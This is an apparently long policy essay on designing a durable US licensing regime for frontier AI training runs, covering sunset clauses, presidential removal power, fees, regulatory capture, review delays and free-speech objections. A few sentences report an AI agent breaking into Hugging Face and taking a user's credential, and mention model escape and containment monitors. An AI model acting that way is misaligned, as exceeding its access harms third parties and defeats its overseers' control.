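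Agencies lasted longer if the law required their leaders to come from both parties, or if they could bypass the usual White House review of their budgets. Fixed terms for leaders seemed to help, but the evidence was weaker. Commissions without such protections were much less durable than agencies with a single head. Lewis thinks protected agencies last because they stay close to what the average member of Congress wants, which gives Congress little reason to close them. That is plausible, but he had to assume it, because nobody has a good measure of hundreds of agencies' policies. Congress may also be protecting the agencies it already likes.

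### The chemical-security programme expires

In 2007 the US government began regulating security at chemical plants that terrorists might attack or steal from. The programme, known as CFATS, resembled licensing in that it had standards and inspectors, but a plant could operate while officials considered its security plan. Companies reported the dangerous chemicals they held, and officials used the reports to decide which sites were high-risk. According to GAO, the programme covered about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities in 2023, and those sites had to meet 18 performance standards.

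Congress had only authorised CFATS temporarily, and its authority was due to end on 27 July 2023. The House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to renew it, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, DHS urge Congress to reauthorize CFATS program, highlighting chemical sector risks*. In the Senate, Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked a quick vote. The Senate did not pass the renewal before the deadline, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA updates CFATS program landing page* (2023).

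The next day the agency in charge, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lost its powers. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that the agency can no longer inspect plants, make them report their chemicals or require them to follow their existing security plans. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported that about 100 inspectors moved to a voluntary advice programme called ChemLock. CISA described confusion and concern even among chemical companies, which had lost a common standard.

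Two and a half years later, the programme had still not restarted. *Reader Comment* (2026), a January post on the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News, said that Congress still needed to pass a chemical-security law and that restarting the work would be difficult. The post also predicted that Congress would keep providing money at pre-lapse levels and that officials would spend most of it on something else, probably immigration enforcement.

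CFATS lapsed when it reached its expiry date, and its earlier renewals had done little to bring its rules up to date. Supporters of expiry dates say that they force legislators to update old rules. But Brian Harrell, a former CISA official, told Industrial Cyber that everybody agreed at each CFATS renewal that the standards needed modernising, and that the department then never did it.

### The Civil Aeronautics Board closes

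Some licensing regimes end because people stop believing in them. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board and its predecessor decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. An airline that wanted a route had to show that the public needed another service. In 40 years they never let a new company join the big national airlines. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside the Board's control and charged much less.

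By the 1970s economists, consumer groups and politicians from both parties wanted to end the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of airline routes and fares, as did Alfred Kahn, the economist who chaired the Board in 1977 and 1978. In 1978 Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act, which removed the Board's powers in stages, and the Board closed at the start of 1985. Airlines still need safety certificates from the Federal Aviation Administration.

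The Board's licences protected airlines from competition, so its critics could measure the harm by comparing fares. Congress also risked little by removing them, since the worst likely result was some airline bankruptcies. The benefit of a licence for a hazardous activity is much harder to see. Suppose abolishing such a licence doubled the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 2%. The chance of ten years without a disaster would still be 82%, compared with 90% if the licence had stayed. Such a decade would therefore be likely even if the licence had been reducing the risk, but it would look like proof that the licence had been useless.

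An AI agency would attract the kind of opposition the Board faced if it started to consider how many AI companies the market needed. A mandate limited to preventing serious harm would give the agency no reason to consider that question.

### One president cancels another's order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, how they were protecting it and how it had performed in safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents demand information from industry. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports routine, but did not finish it before Biden left office.

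Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. His administration argued that the order imposed unnecessary government control on AI and held back innovation. The reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months. Trump could end it on his own because Congress had never voted for it.

The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up in 2023 to test models, fared better. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to concentrate on national-security risks such as hacking and biological weapons, examine foreign models, and guard against burdensome regulation of American companies abroad. This changed its purpose considerably, but it kept its voluntary tests, which OpenAI now wants to make compulsory. The institute was useful to the new government and the companies, whereas the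 reporting rule mostly created work for the companies.

### The NRC changes from within

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept its licensing powers but changed a great deal since 23 May 2025, when Trump signed Executive Order 14300. The order gives it 18 months to decide on a new reactor and a year to decide on extending the life of an existing one. The NRC must also finish rewriting its regulations by late November 2026, and reconsider how it judges the danger of low doses of radiation. The rewrite includes even the new Part 53.

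The reasons Trump gave in the order resemble the older complaint that the NRC refuses too much. He argued that the agency tried to protect people from trivial risks and ignored the harm of having too little electricity. He noted that only two of the reactors it had approved since 1978 had entered commercial operation. He wanted to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. The quick Kemmerer review somewhat supports his case, since nobody has shown that the staff missed anything.

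The order also required the NRC to reorganise and cut staff, though it allowed licensing teams to grow. The agency has since lost many of its most experienced people and may lose more. A deadline and a staff cut make each other worse. Suppose a review used to occupy 20 people for 18 months, or 30 person-years of work. If the agency loses a quarter of those people, the same 18 months allows only 22.5 person-years, so the reviewers must work more efficiently or check less.

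The NRC has also become less independent. A February 2025 order requires agencies like it to send important regulations to the White House for review before issuing them. Trump's dismissal of Commissioner Hanson and the narrower role for outside safety experts reduced its independence further. Critics such as the Union of Concerned Scientists fear that officials will approve weak designs because the president wants reactors quickly.

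No accident has proved the critics right, but serious accidents are so rare that one would be unlikely this soon even if the critics were right. The legal standard has not changed. In a study like Lewis's, the NRC would count as a survivor.

### Firing commissioners and reading statutes

Hanson's dismissal was legally doubtful when it happened but would be much easier to defend today. In March 2025 Trump had fired both Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The FTC's statute allowed a president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Trump alleged none of these. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for him in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

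The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that, in the majority's view, the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to remove anyone who exercises it for him. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect FTC commissioners from removal without cause. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), the only remaining exception is for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". The dissenters objected that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

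CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling* counts more than two dozen agencies with similar protections against firing. In a separate case the same day, the Court kept the protections for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's distinct history. An AI licensing agency could hardly qualify for an exception, because it would issue binding rules and enforce them against companies, which the Court considers executive work.

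The fixed term suggested earlier for the head of a licensing unit would therefore not stop a president from dismissing her. The Court left open whether Congress can still protect "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official. But an official who makes the final decision on licences probably has too much power to count as inferior. Congress would have to choose between giving her that power and trying to protect her from dismissal.

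Congress can still require the Senate to confirm the agency's leaders, and can bar a commission from acting without a quorum or a large majority. A licensing commission without a quorum could not grant licences, so a president who wanted training runs approved would have to nominate people the Senate would accept. But a president could also block all runs by leaving the seats empty. Party-balance rules usually limit how many members one party may have without guaranteeing the other party any. After the firings of March 2025, the only two FTC commissioners left were Republicans.

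The courts have also changed how they read the statutes that agencies enforce. For 40 years after the 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges normally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended this in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means, though they may find the agency's view persuasive. Accounting Today's *Supreme Court expands president's power to fire officials* places *Slaughter* in a series of decisions limiting regulators, along with this change and new limits on agencies' in-house judges.

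Suppose a law requires a licence for "training" above 10²⁶ FLOP and doesn't say whether reinforcement learning counts. Under *Chevron*, the agency could have decided that it did, and a court would probably have accepted that reading. Today a judge would interpret the word herself, and a developer might persuade her that it ordinarily means only pretraining. Congress can avoid this by directing the agency to decide by rule which computation counts. Courts still respect a choice that a statute clearly gives to an agency, as long as the agency stays within the statute's limits and explains its reasoning. They are also still reluctant to second-guess technical findings, such as whether a developer's monitors work.

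### What could protect a training licence?

A sunset clause makes it easier to pass a law, because doubtful legislators can agree to try it for a few years. It also removes a bad regime without anyone having to organise a repeal. But a good regime will also lapse if a single renewal fails. If Congress had to renew a licensing law every four years, and each renewal had a 95% chance of passing, the law would have a 77% chance of surviving five renewals (0.95⁵).

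Whether a licensing regime lasts depends heavily on which parts of it expire. When the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards lapsed, both the companies' duties and the government's powers ended. The fees that drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for reviews expire every five years, but the ban on selling unapproved drugs is permanent. If Congress let the fees lapse, the FDA would lose reviewers and companies would wait longer for approval. Both therefore want the fees renewed, and Congress has renewed them every time since it introduced them in 1992. An AI law could likewise make the ban on unlicensed training runs permanent and have the fees expire periodically.

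Fees can protect an agency's budget only if the agency may spend them without legislative approval. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates, but Congress still decides each year how much it may spend. Full control over its own income would protect an AI agency from a hostile Congress, but it would also make it harder for Congress to curb wasteful spending. There are about five frontier developers, so a fee-funded agency would lose perhaps a fifth of its income if one of them stopped training large models, and it should keep a reserve to cover that loss.

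Fixed terms never limited presidential control as much as they seemed to. Lewis cites research showing that presidents took control of the National Labor Relations Board through ordinary appointments within about two years on average. Now that presidents can dismiss commissioners, a term mainly sets the date by which the Senate gets another say in who holds the seat. That is useful if the official is bad, but it also means a good one has to leave.

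A duty in a statute is the most durable of these protections because only Congress can change it. The NRC's safety standard has survived both a new mission statement and Executive Order 14300. Outdated duties also survive, such as the NRC's duty to hold a hearing even when nobody contests a permit, as with Kemmerer's. But a duty has little effect unless somebody can sue when the agency ignores it. A developer can challenge a refusal, but a member of the public may struggle to show that a careless approval has harmed her personally. Congress could expressly let state governments sue, though they would also have to show some injury.

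### Ten years of a training licence

Suppose a licensing law takes effect on 1 January 2030. The agency has 60 reviewers, who together cost $24 million and review ten training runs a year. In the weak version of the law, Congress sets the agency's budget annually and the whole law expires after seven years, as the testing programme in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would. In the strong version, the ban on unlicensed runs is permanent, the agency may spend the fees it collects, and only its power to charge them expires after seven years.

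| Event | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| 2032: Congress cuts public funding by a third | 40 reviewers remain, enough for six or seven runs a year. | Fees of $2.4 million a run keep all 60. |
| January 2033: a president hostile to licensing takes office | He replaces the agency's head with someone who approves every run. | He can do the same, but the new head must publish reasons that meet the statutory test, and a state may sue. |
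| 31 December 2036: Congress misses the renewal | The ban and all licence conditions end. | The ban and conditions continue, and the agency lives on its reserve. |

The budget cut would cause damage gradually. After two years, about seven runs would be waiting for review, and their developers would complain that the agency was incompetent. Reviewers would feel pressure to clear the queue by reading less. The strong version avoids this with a fee of $2.4 million, which is only 1% of the chip cost of the hypothetical 100-day run.

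Neither version does very well against the hostile president. Published reasons would embarrass a head who approved a run after the monitors had failed their test, and a court might overturn the decision, but a lawsuit could easily take longer than the run. The president could also let experienced reviewers leave without replacing them, however much money the fees brought in. Under the strong law, the next government would still have the power to refuse a licence, but it might have few people left who know how to use that power.

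The two versions of the law differ most clearly after the missed renewal. Imagine a developer that started a run on 1 November 2036 and is due to begin reinforcement learning on 20 January 2037. Under the weak law it needs no consent by then, even if in December the agency had serious doubts about its containment. The strong law still requires it to satisfy the reviewers. That developer also has good reason to ask Congress to restore the fees, which it will need for its next application.

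The strong version could end up halting all large runs. Once the reserve ran out, nobody could review applications, so the permanent ban would apply to every developer. A senator who wanted to stop frontier AI could cause this by blocking the renewal, as Paul did with CFATS. Congress should therefore require the Treasury to cover the reviewers' pay if the fees lapse. It should also give the agency a deadline for decisions that developers can enforce in court, but a missed deadline should not count as approval.

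Even a law that survived all this might have the wrong compute threshold. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient every year for the whole decade, which is not a safe assumption, they would improve by a factor of about 59,000. A single H100 could then match a 10²⁶ run from 2030 in about seven weeks. The statute should require Congress to vote on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three years, on the bounds within which the agency may set the threshold. If Congress missed a vote, the old bounds would stay in force.

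## Does licensing protect established firms, delay useful work or invite political abuse?

A licensing requirement for AI training could last for decades and still do more harm than good. Some critics expect the largest AI companies to use it against smaller ones. Others think waiting for approval would delay useful work, or that politicians would withhold licences from companies they dislike. In the United States, a developer could also argue that training a model is a form of speech, which the government needs a good reason to restrict.

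### Would the largest developers benefit?

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known reason to expect licensing to protect established firms. Stigler (1971) treated regulation as something industries obtain from politicians in exchange for votes and money. A government can do things for an industry that no company can do for itself, such as keeping out newcomers, holding back rival products or fixing prices. Carrigan and Coglianese explain that Stigler's view challenged the idea that regulation exists only to serve the public.

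Industries often win contests over regulation because their gains are concentrated. Suppose a rule against newcomers brings five companies a combined $1 billion a year at the expense of 100 million customers. Each company gains an average of $200 million, which would pay for a lot of lobbying, while the average customer loses $10 and probably never hears of the rule.

Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways specialised in long journeys, on which trucks competed little. The Civil Aeronautics Board's protection of the big airlines fits the theory even better. But Stigler claimed that industries acquire regulation "as a rule", and ProMarket puts overclaiming first among his article's weaknesses. The theory doesn't easily explain why Congress passed a drug safety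 law in 1938, just after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths.

Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, has since defended a milder version. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he points out that even a rule that improves health or safety can reduce competition. For example, proving a drug safe and effective is expensive, and a large company can afford it much more easily than a small one.

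*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) raises similar doubts about AI licensing, arguing that standards are hard to write for general-purpose models, that agencies would struggle to supervise licensees, and that licensing might favour established firms. Stanford HAI's summary of the work, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, warns that requiring a licence could also impede useful safety research by developers with less money. It adds that many of these problems affect registration, disclosure and auditing too.

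They also ask whether a rule addresses the harm that worries people. They found that Wikipedia gave much the same pointers on starting a pandemic as a chatbot had given some students in 2023. Controls on laboratories and their suppliers might therefore prevent more harm than a licence for language models. The comparison has aged, since an AI system has broken into Hugging Face, which an encyclopaedia could not do. But the question is still a good one, because a training licence would do little about a small specialised model that designs toxic chemicals.

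Altman's record is ambiguous evidence for Stigler's theory. He asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, when OpenAI was ahead of nearly everyone. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous", although OpenAI was by then much larger and still had many competitors that such a rule might have kept out. In September 2026, *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from Amuse on X, cited a Washington Examiner report that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing parts of the FRONTIER Act. A company may support a rule because it is sensible or because it hurts competitors, so estimating what a licence would cost a newcomer is more useful than guessing at motives.

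Suppose an application takes 20 people six months, at $500,000 a year each, and outside tests cost $3 million. The fee is $2.4 million, as in the previous example, and reviews delay the run by ten days. The large developer and the start-up each plan the imaginary run of 50,000 chips, while the small firm plans a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| | Large developer | Start-up with rich investors | Small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
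| Chips for the run | $240 million | $240 million | $14 million |
| Fee | $2.4 million | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| Application and tests | $8 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| Ten days of idle chips | Nothing, because it has other work for them | $24 million | $1.4 million |
| Total cost of the licence | $10.4 million | $34.4 million | $11.8 million |
| Share of the chip cost | 4% | 14% | 85% |

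The same permission would cost the start-up over three times as much as the large developer, almost entirely because the start-up's chips would sit idle while it waited. Quick reviews would therefore help competition more than low fees would.

These costs would matter little to the biggest companies. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, or about $52 billion a year. Even at the start-up's price, two licences a year would add about 0.13% to that spending.

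The small firm shows why an exemption based on scale matters. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would exempt it, but the 10²⁵ threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill would nearly double the cost of its run. Lowering the threshold as algorithms improved would bring in more such firms. *Certified Safe* cites a 2024 forecast that matching a model at the American threshold would cost only $1 million by 2028, and no developer would spend $10 million on permission for a run at that price.

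*Certified Safe* suggests using licence fees to subsidise small and new applicants. That could work for one or two applicants, but covering the full cost for five small firms would take $59 million a year, more than twice what the agency would collect from ten licences. It would be more realistic to give efficient models a shorter review, perhaps covering only security and the one or two abilities that worry the authority most.

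Experienced applicants would also have an advantage that newcomers can't easily buy. *Certified Safe* notes that companies with many products tend to get quicker approvals and face lighter demands for evidence. Judging developers partly by their past forecasts, as suggested earlier, would increase this advantage, because a new firm has no forecasts to judge. The authority could let newcomers build a record by filing forecasts for smaller runs that need no licence.

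A shortage of inspectors can also become a barrier. Amuse on X imagines a city where only three firms are qualified to inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, so the shortage has the same effect as a ban. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office to check each year whether there were enough independent verifiers and whether new ones could enter the market. This check is a sensible precaution, but somebody would still have to train more verifiers.

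### Can approval help a newcomer?

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, views approval more favourably. In his work on the FDA, including the history *Reputation and Power* (2010), he argues that approval can create the confidence a market depends on. Patients can't tell a good pill from a useless one by looking at it, and often can't by taking it. If anyone may sell anything, sensible patients distrust unfamiliar brands and honest companies lose sales. A strict regulator makes an approved drug from an unknown company nearly as credible as one from a famous company.

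A licence could help an AI start-up sell to hospitals or banks. These customers can easily check whether a model writes good code, but not whether it might misuse their passwords six months later. With a licence, the start-up could show that experts had looked into that risk.

But the argument is weaker for a training licence than for drug approval. Drug approval protects the buyer, whereas a training licence mostly protects strangers, such as the Hugging Face user whose credential an OpenAI agent took. Customers may not pay extra to protect strangers. They would also learn little about the finished model from knowing that its developer had passed checks before training.

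### How much delay would a licence cause?

Critics of licensing often cite NuScale, an Oregon company that designs small reactors. NuScale has said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing its first design for the NRC. It applied at the end of 2016, and the agency accepted the application in March 2017. The NRC finished its technical review in August 2020, but the certification didn't take effect until February 2023, mainly because the agency issues design certifications as formal rules.

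The $500 million includes engineering that NuScale would have needed anyway, and the company could have spread the cost over many plants. NuScale already had its certificate when its first customer, a group of towns and utilities in the western United States, cancelled the Idaho project in November 2023. The project's estimated cost had risen to $9.3 billion, the expected price of its electricity had gone up by about half, and too few utilities had signed up. A faster review might have let the project start before interest rates and steel prices rose, but it would not have attracted customers at the higher price. The NRC approved a more powerful version of the design in May 2025, less than two years after accepting the application, which suggests that part of the original delay came from unfamiliarity with the design.

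Peltzman made the strongest statistical case against delay in his 1973 study of American drug law. In 1962 Congress had begun requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Companies introduced an average of more than 40 drugs with new active ingredients a year before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier years to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed nearly all of the fall to it. He estimated that the law hurt patients about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on prescriptions, because the useful drugs they lost were worth far more than the money they saved by not buying useless ones.

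Later researchers accepted that the law had slowed innovation but disputed how much. The number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and the thalidomide disaster might have made companies more careful even without the law. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain and found that the productivity of drug research in the 1960s fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. On those figures, the stricter American law could explain the additional halving in the United States but not the whole decline. Britain was an imperfect comparison because it had begun its own safety reviews.

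A count of new drugs also gives a breakthrough the same weight as a slight variation on an old sedative. After 1962, the National Academy of Sciences reviewed drugs already on sale and found no good evidence for many of their makers' claims, so some of the drugs that never reached the market were no loss.

An AI authority can avoid the most expensive part of the 1962 law, the requirement to prove that a product works, by judging only whether a training run is safe. Proving that a drug works takes years of trials on patients, while much of the evidence on a run's safety would come from tests lasting days or weeks.

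### Ways to shorten the wait

Congress could set a deadline after which an application succeeds automatically. It tried this in 1938, when it gave the FDA 60 days to object to a new drug. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence was weak and kept restarting the 60 days by declaring the application incomplete. Meanwhile, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962. *Certified Safe* gives the number of American children affected as 17, against thousands in Europe. If the FDA had let the 60 days run out, thalidomide would have been approved automatically. Congress ended automatic approval in 1962.

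A deadline is safer without automatic approval, but it can still distort decisions. In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported that the FDA approved unusually many drugs just before its deadlines, and that those drugs were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA challenged the data, and the researchers corrected some errors but stood by their main finding. An AI authority could reduce the time pressure by letting a reviewer extend the deadline once if the reasons are published.

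Extra staff would probably help more. *Certified Safe* reports that the FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, while the number of approvals rose. Fees from drug companies paid for many more reviewers during that period. Even a little spare capacity can make a large difference. If applications arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, a simple formula for the average wait before a review starts is:

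W = λ/(μ(μ − λ))

λ is the number of applications a year and μ is the number the agency can review. With ten applications and capacity for 12, the wait is 10/(12 × 2) years, or five months. With capacity for 15, it is 10/(15 × 5) years, or about seven weeks. At the staffing and pay assumed earlier, the difference is 18 reviewers, who would cost $7.2 million a year. One developer would lose that much in three days of idle chips. The wait would be shorter still if developers booked their reviews in advance, as they could for runs that they plan months ahead.

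The authority could also give permission in stages, as in the earlier example, so that reviewers examine the containment while the model is still learning to predict text. The developer loses little if the authority then approves the next stage, but if it refuses, the developer will already have spent most of its money.

Changing the rules could take longer than reviewing a run. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes the usual American procedure: up to 90 days for the White House to review a draft rule, 30 to 60 days for public comments, and up to 90 more days for the White House to review the final version. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time the agency spends writing. Another law requires agencies to get approval for the forms they use to collect information. Mark and Scher say this can take 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268.

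They want Congress to exempt the AI agency from these requirements. That is reasonable for urgent safety rules, and by their account about a third of federal rules already skip the notice stage. But public comment lets outsiders object when an agency writes a rule to suit one company. Accepting comments after a temporary rule takes effect, as suggested earlier, would keep that protection.

### Would foreign rivals catch up?

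A delay in the United States could matter more if China keeps moving ahead. President Trump seems to find this argument persuasive. The Hoover Institution reports that he withdrew a more ambitious draft of his June 2026 order because he didn't want to hinder American leadership in AI. *Certified Safe*, which supports licensing, also lists regulatory delay among the hardest problems with licensing, because no company's lead in AI lasts longer than a year.

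The objection is much stronger against refusals, or a long pause like the one in Sanders and Casar's bill, than against ordinary reviews. Suppose American developers are six months ahead, release two generations of models a year, and lose ten days to reviews each time. They would lose 20 days a year, so the lead would last about nine years if nothing else changed. A single refusal that stopped every American developer for six months would eliminate the whole lead.

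The theft of a model could also end the lead overnight. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing American models. If he is right, a licence that forced developers to protect their models could preserve more of the lead than the reviews would lose.

International agreement would be a better answer to the problem of refusals. If both countries refuse to allow unsafe runs, neither falls behind by doing so. Each would need to check the other's data centres, and a country that already licensed its own runs would have the inspectors and records to make that easier. Wiblin thinks stricter controls on chip exports would strengthen America's position in any negotiation with China, but they might equally persuade China to build its own chips and ignore any offer of an agreement.

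No such agreement exists, so an American authority would have to decide doubtful cases without one. It shouldn't approve a run that it expects to cause a disaster just because a rival might start a similar one, since the rival's run wouldn't make the approved one any safer.

### Could a government use licences against its critics?

Officials who can refuse a licence can also put pressure on its holder by hinting that they might. In September 1972 President Nixon was recorded saying that the Washington Post would have "damnable" problems because it owned television stations whose licences needed renewing. A few months later, groups that included Nixon's supporters challenged the licences of the Post's two stations in Florida. The Post kept both, but only after a long and expensive legal fight. In September 2025 the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission criticised the comedian Jimmy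 Kimmel and reminded broadcasters of their licence obligations. Although the Commission had not revoked any licences, ABC suspended Kimmel's programme the same day, then brought it back within a week.

Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, opposes an AI licensing body partly for this reason. He helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, so he is not simply a critic of Trump. He expects both the industry and its opponents to pressure such a body, and thinks licensing would concentrate too much power over a technology with so many uses.

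The administration's framework for frontier models carries the same danger, even without a licensing statute. Because the administration hasn't published the framework, a developer can't prove that it met the standard or that a competitor got easier treatment. The Center for American Progress, a think tank hostile to the administration, says officials could let the Republican Party but not the Democratic Party use a new model before an election, hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's in which the president's family had invested, or secretly demand changes to a model's political answers. These cases are hypothetical, and the think tank doesn't show that any of them has occurred. But the administration has already issued an order against "woke AI" and is fighting Anthropic in court over the company's designation as a supply-chain risk.

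Ball's worry is justified, but the president gained this power even without a licensing law. Congress should compare a licence that has safeguards with the informal pressure companies already face.

Published criteria are the most useful safeguard against political abuse because they limit the reasons an official can plausibly give for a refusal. If a developer's monitors must catch all 300 planted incidents, a developer whose monitors do so passes that test even if it has criticized the president. A vaguer requirement, such as "reasonable assurance", makes it easier for an official to present a grudge as a technical doubt. The authority can't avoid all vague requirements, so it should give written reasons whenever it relies on one. A court or a rival developer could then compare the reasons from several cases to see whether the authority had accepted the same weakness from another developer.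 Where security prevented full publication, reviewers with clearances could make the comparison.

Court review would give developers only limited protection against improper licensing decisions. A judge can overturn a decision that ignores the evidence or rests on reasons Congress didn't allow. But a developer needs a result within weeks and will need the same officials' approval for its next run, so it may prefer not to sue. Judges can fairly easily suspend an order against a model already in use, but without a full hearing, few would order an authority to let a possibly dangerous run begin. A special panel of judges with technical advisers and a 30-day limit for rulings would help.

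Emergency orders that expire, like those in the FRONTIER Act, keep one suspicious decision from lasting indefinitely. A determined president could still issue another order, but each renewal would need new findings that a court could examine.

The Center also suggests letting Congress override the executive's restrictions. This would be difficult, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can overturn an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Wiblin puts the incoming Democratic majority at 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. Even if united, they would need 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives to defeat a veto. Congress could instead make restrictions expire after, say, 90 days unless it votes to continue them. The president could not veto the expiry, but a minority of senators could let a necessary restriction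 lapse.

Congressional oversight would probably work best in a more modest form. The authority could report every refusal, and every White House contact about an application, to the leading members of both parties on the relevant committees. An official would be less likely to do a president a favour if the president's opponents would learn of it within a week.

Developers would also have a constitutional defence against demands about content. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not use their regulatory power to coerce companies into suppressing speech. If an official threatened to withhold a licence unless a model praised the president, the developer would have a strong case, but it would need to prove the threat and be willing to risk suing.

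### Is training a model a form of speech?

The same constitutional protection could also be a problem for the licence itself. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The government treated encryption software as a weapon, so he needed an export licence before he could publish the code. In 1996 a district court agreed with him that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech. An appeal panel also ruled for him in 1999, by two votes to one. The full appeals court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government then relaxed its rules and the dispute ended without a binding decision.

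Mark and Scher use the case to consider First Amendment protection separately for an AI model's training software, weights and output. They think the amendment probably protects the software, because engineers write it in a readable language and discuss it with one another. They think it probably doesn't protect the weights, which are numbers that nobody reads and that only instruct a machine. They expect courts to protect much of the text a model produces, but as the speech of the person using it or because readers have a right to receive it, not because the model has rights of its own.

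On this view, a training licence is fairly defensible because the computation it covers communicates nothing. The developer could still publish its software and argue for its methods, and would need permission only to run the software on tens of thousands of chips.

A developer could reply that the same is true of a printing press. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although neither paper nor ink expresses anything by itself. Developers also shape their models' answers on politics, religion and many other subjects, much as newspapers edit their articles. Mark and Scher acknowledge the argument that a language model's functional parts can't be separated from its expressive parts.

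Much would then depend on whether a court thought the licence regulated what the model says. Courts usually uphold a rule that ignores the content of speech if it is substantially related to an important public interest. Appeals courts have accepted limits on software for copying protected DVDs on roughly this basis. A rule aimed at particular content must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and courts uphold few such rules. The checks on theft, containment and emergency shutdown in the earlier example don't concern content, but a test of whether the finished model will explain how to make a biological weapon plainly does. The early hold points would therefore be easier to defend in court than the later ones, although the later ones rest on better evidence.

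Mark and Scher think the government could win even under the stricter test. They rely on a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching terrorist organisations how to resolve disputes peacefully, without proof that any attack was imminent. Helping someone make a biological weapon is similar enough for the comparison to hold. They admit that some judges may find the danger of a model escaping human control too abstract, though the July attack gives the government more concrete evidence than it had when they wrote.

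The burden of proof could cause more trouble than the level of danger. When officials must approve speech in advance, the Supreme Court has required clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and proof from the government that a refusal is justified. Most of these would be good features of any licence, but requiring proof from the government conflicts with making developers prove that their runs are safe. Mark and Scher note that the full set of safeguards isn't necessary when a scheme is content-neutral. A statute should therefore put the burden on the developer for security and containment, and on the government in court if a refusal depends on the content of the model's output.

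The authority should also be wary of using licence conditions to stop developers from publishing research. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The Supreme Court has set a very high standard for allowing such bans, and an article about training methods is much more obviously speech than a training run is.

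When Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, the Supreme Court had not decided whether software is speech or whether the First Amendment protects the output of language models. Bernstein wanted to publish his code, so his case did not settle whether running a program on a huge scale counts as expression. Congress should put the security conditions and the tests of a model's output in separate provisions, so that a court could strike down the tests without removing the requirement to protect the model from theft.
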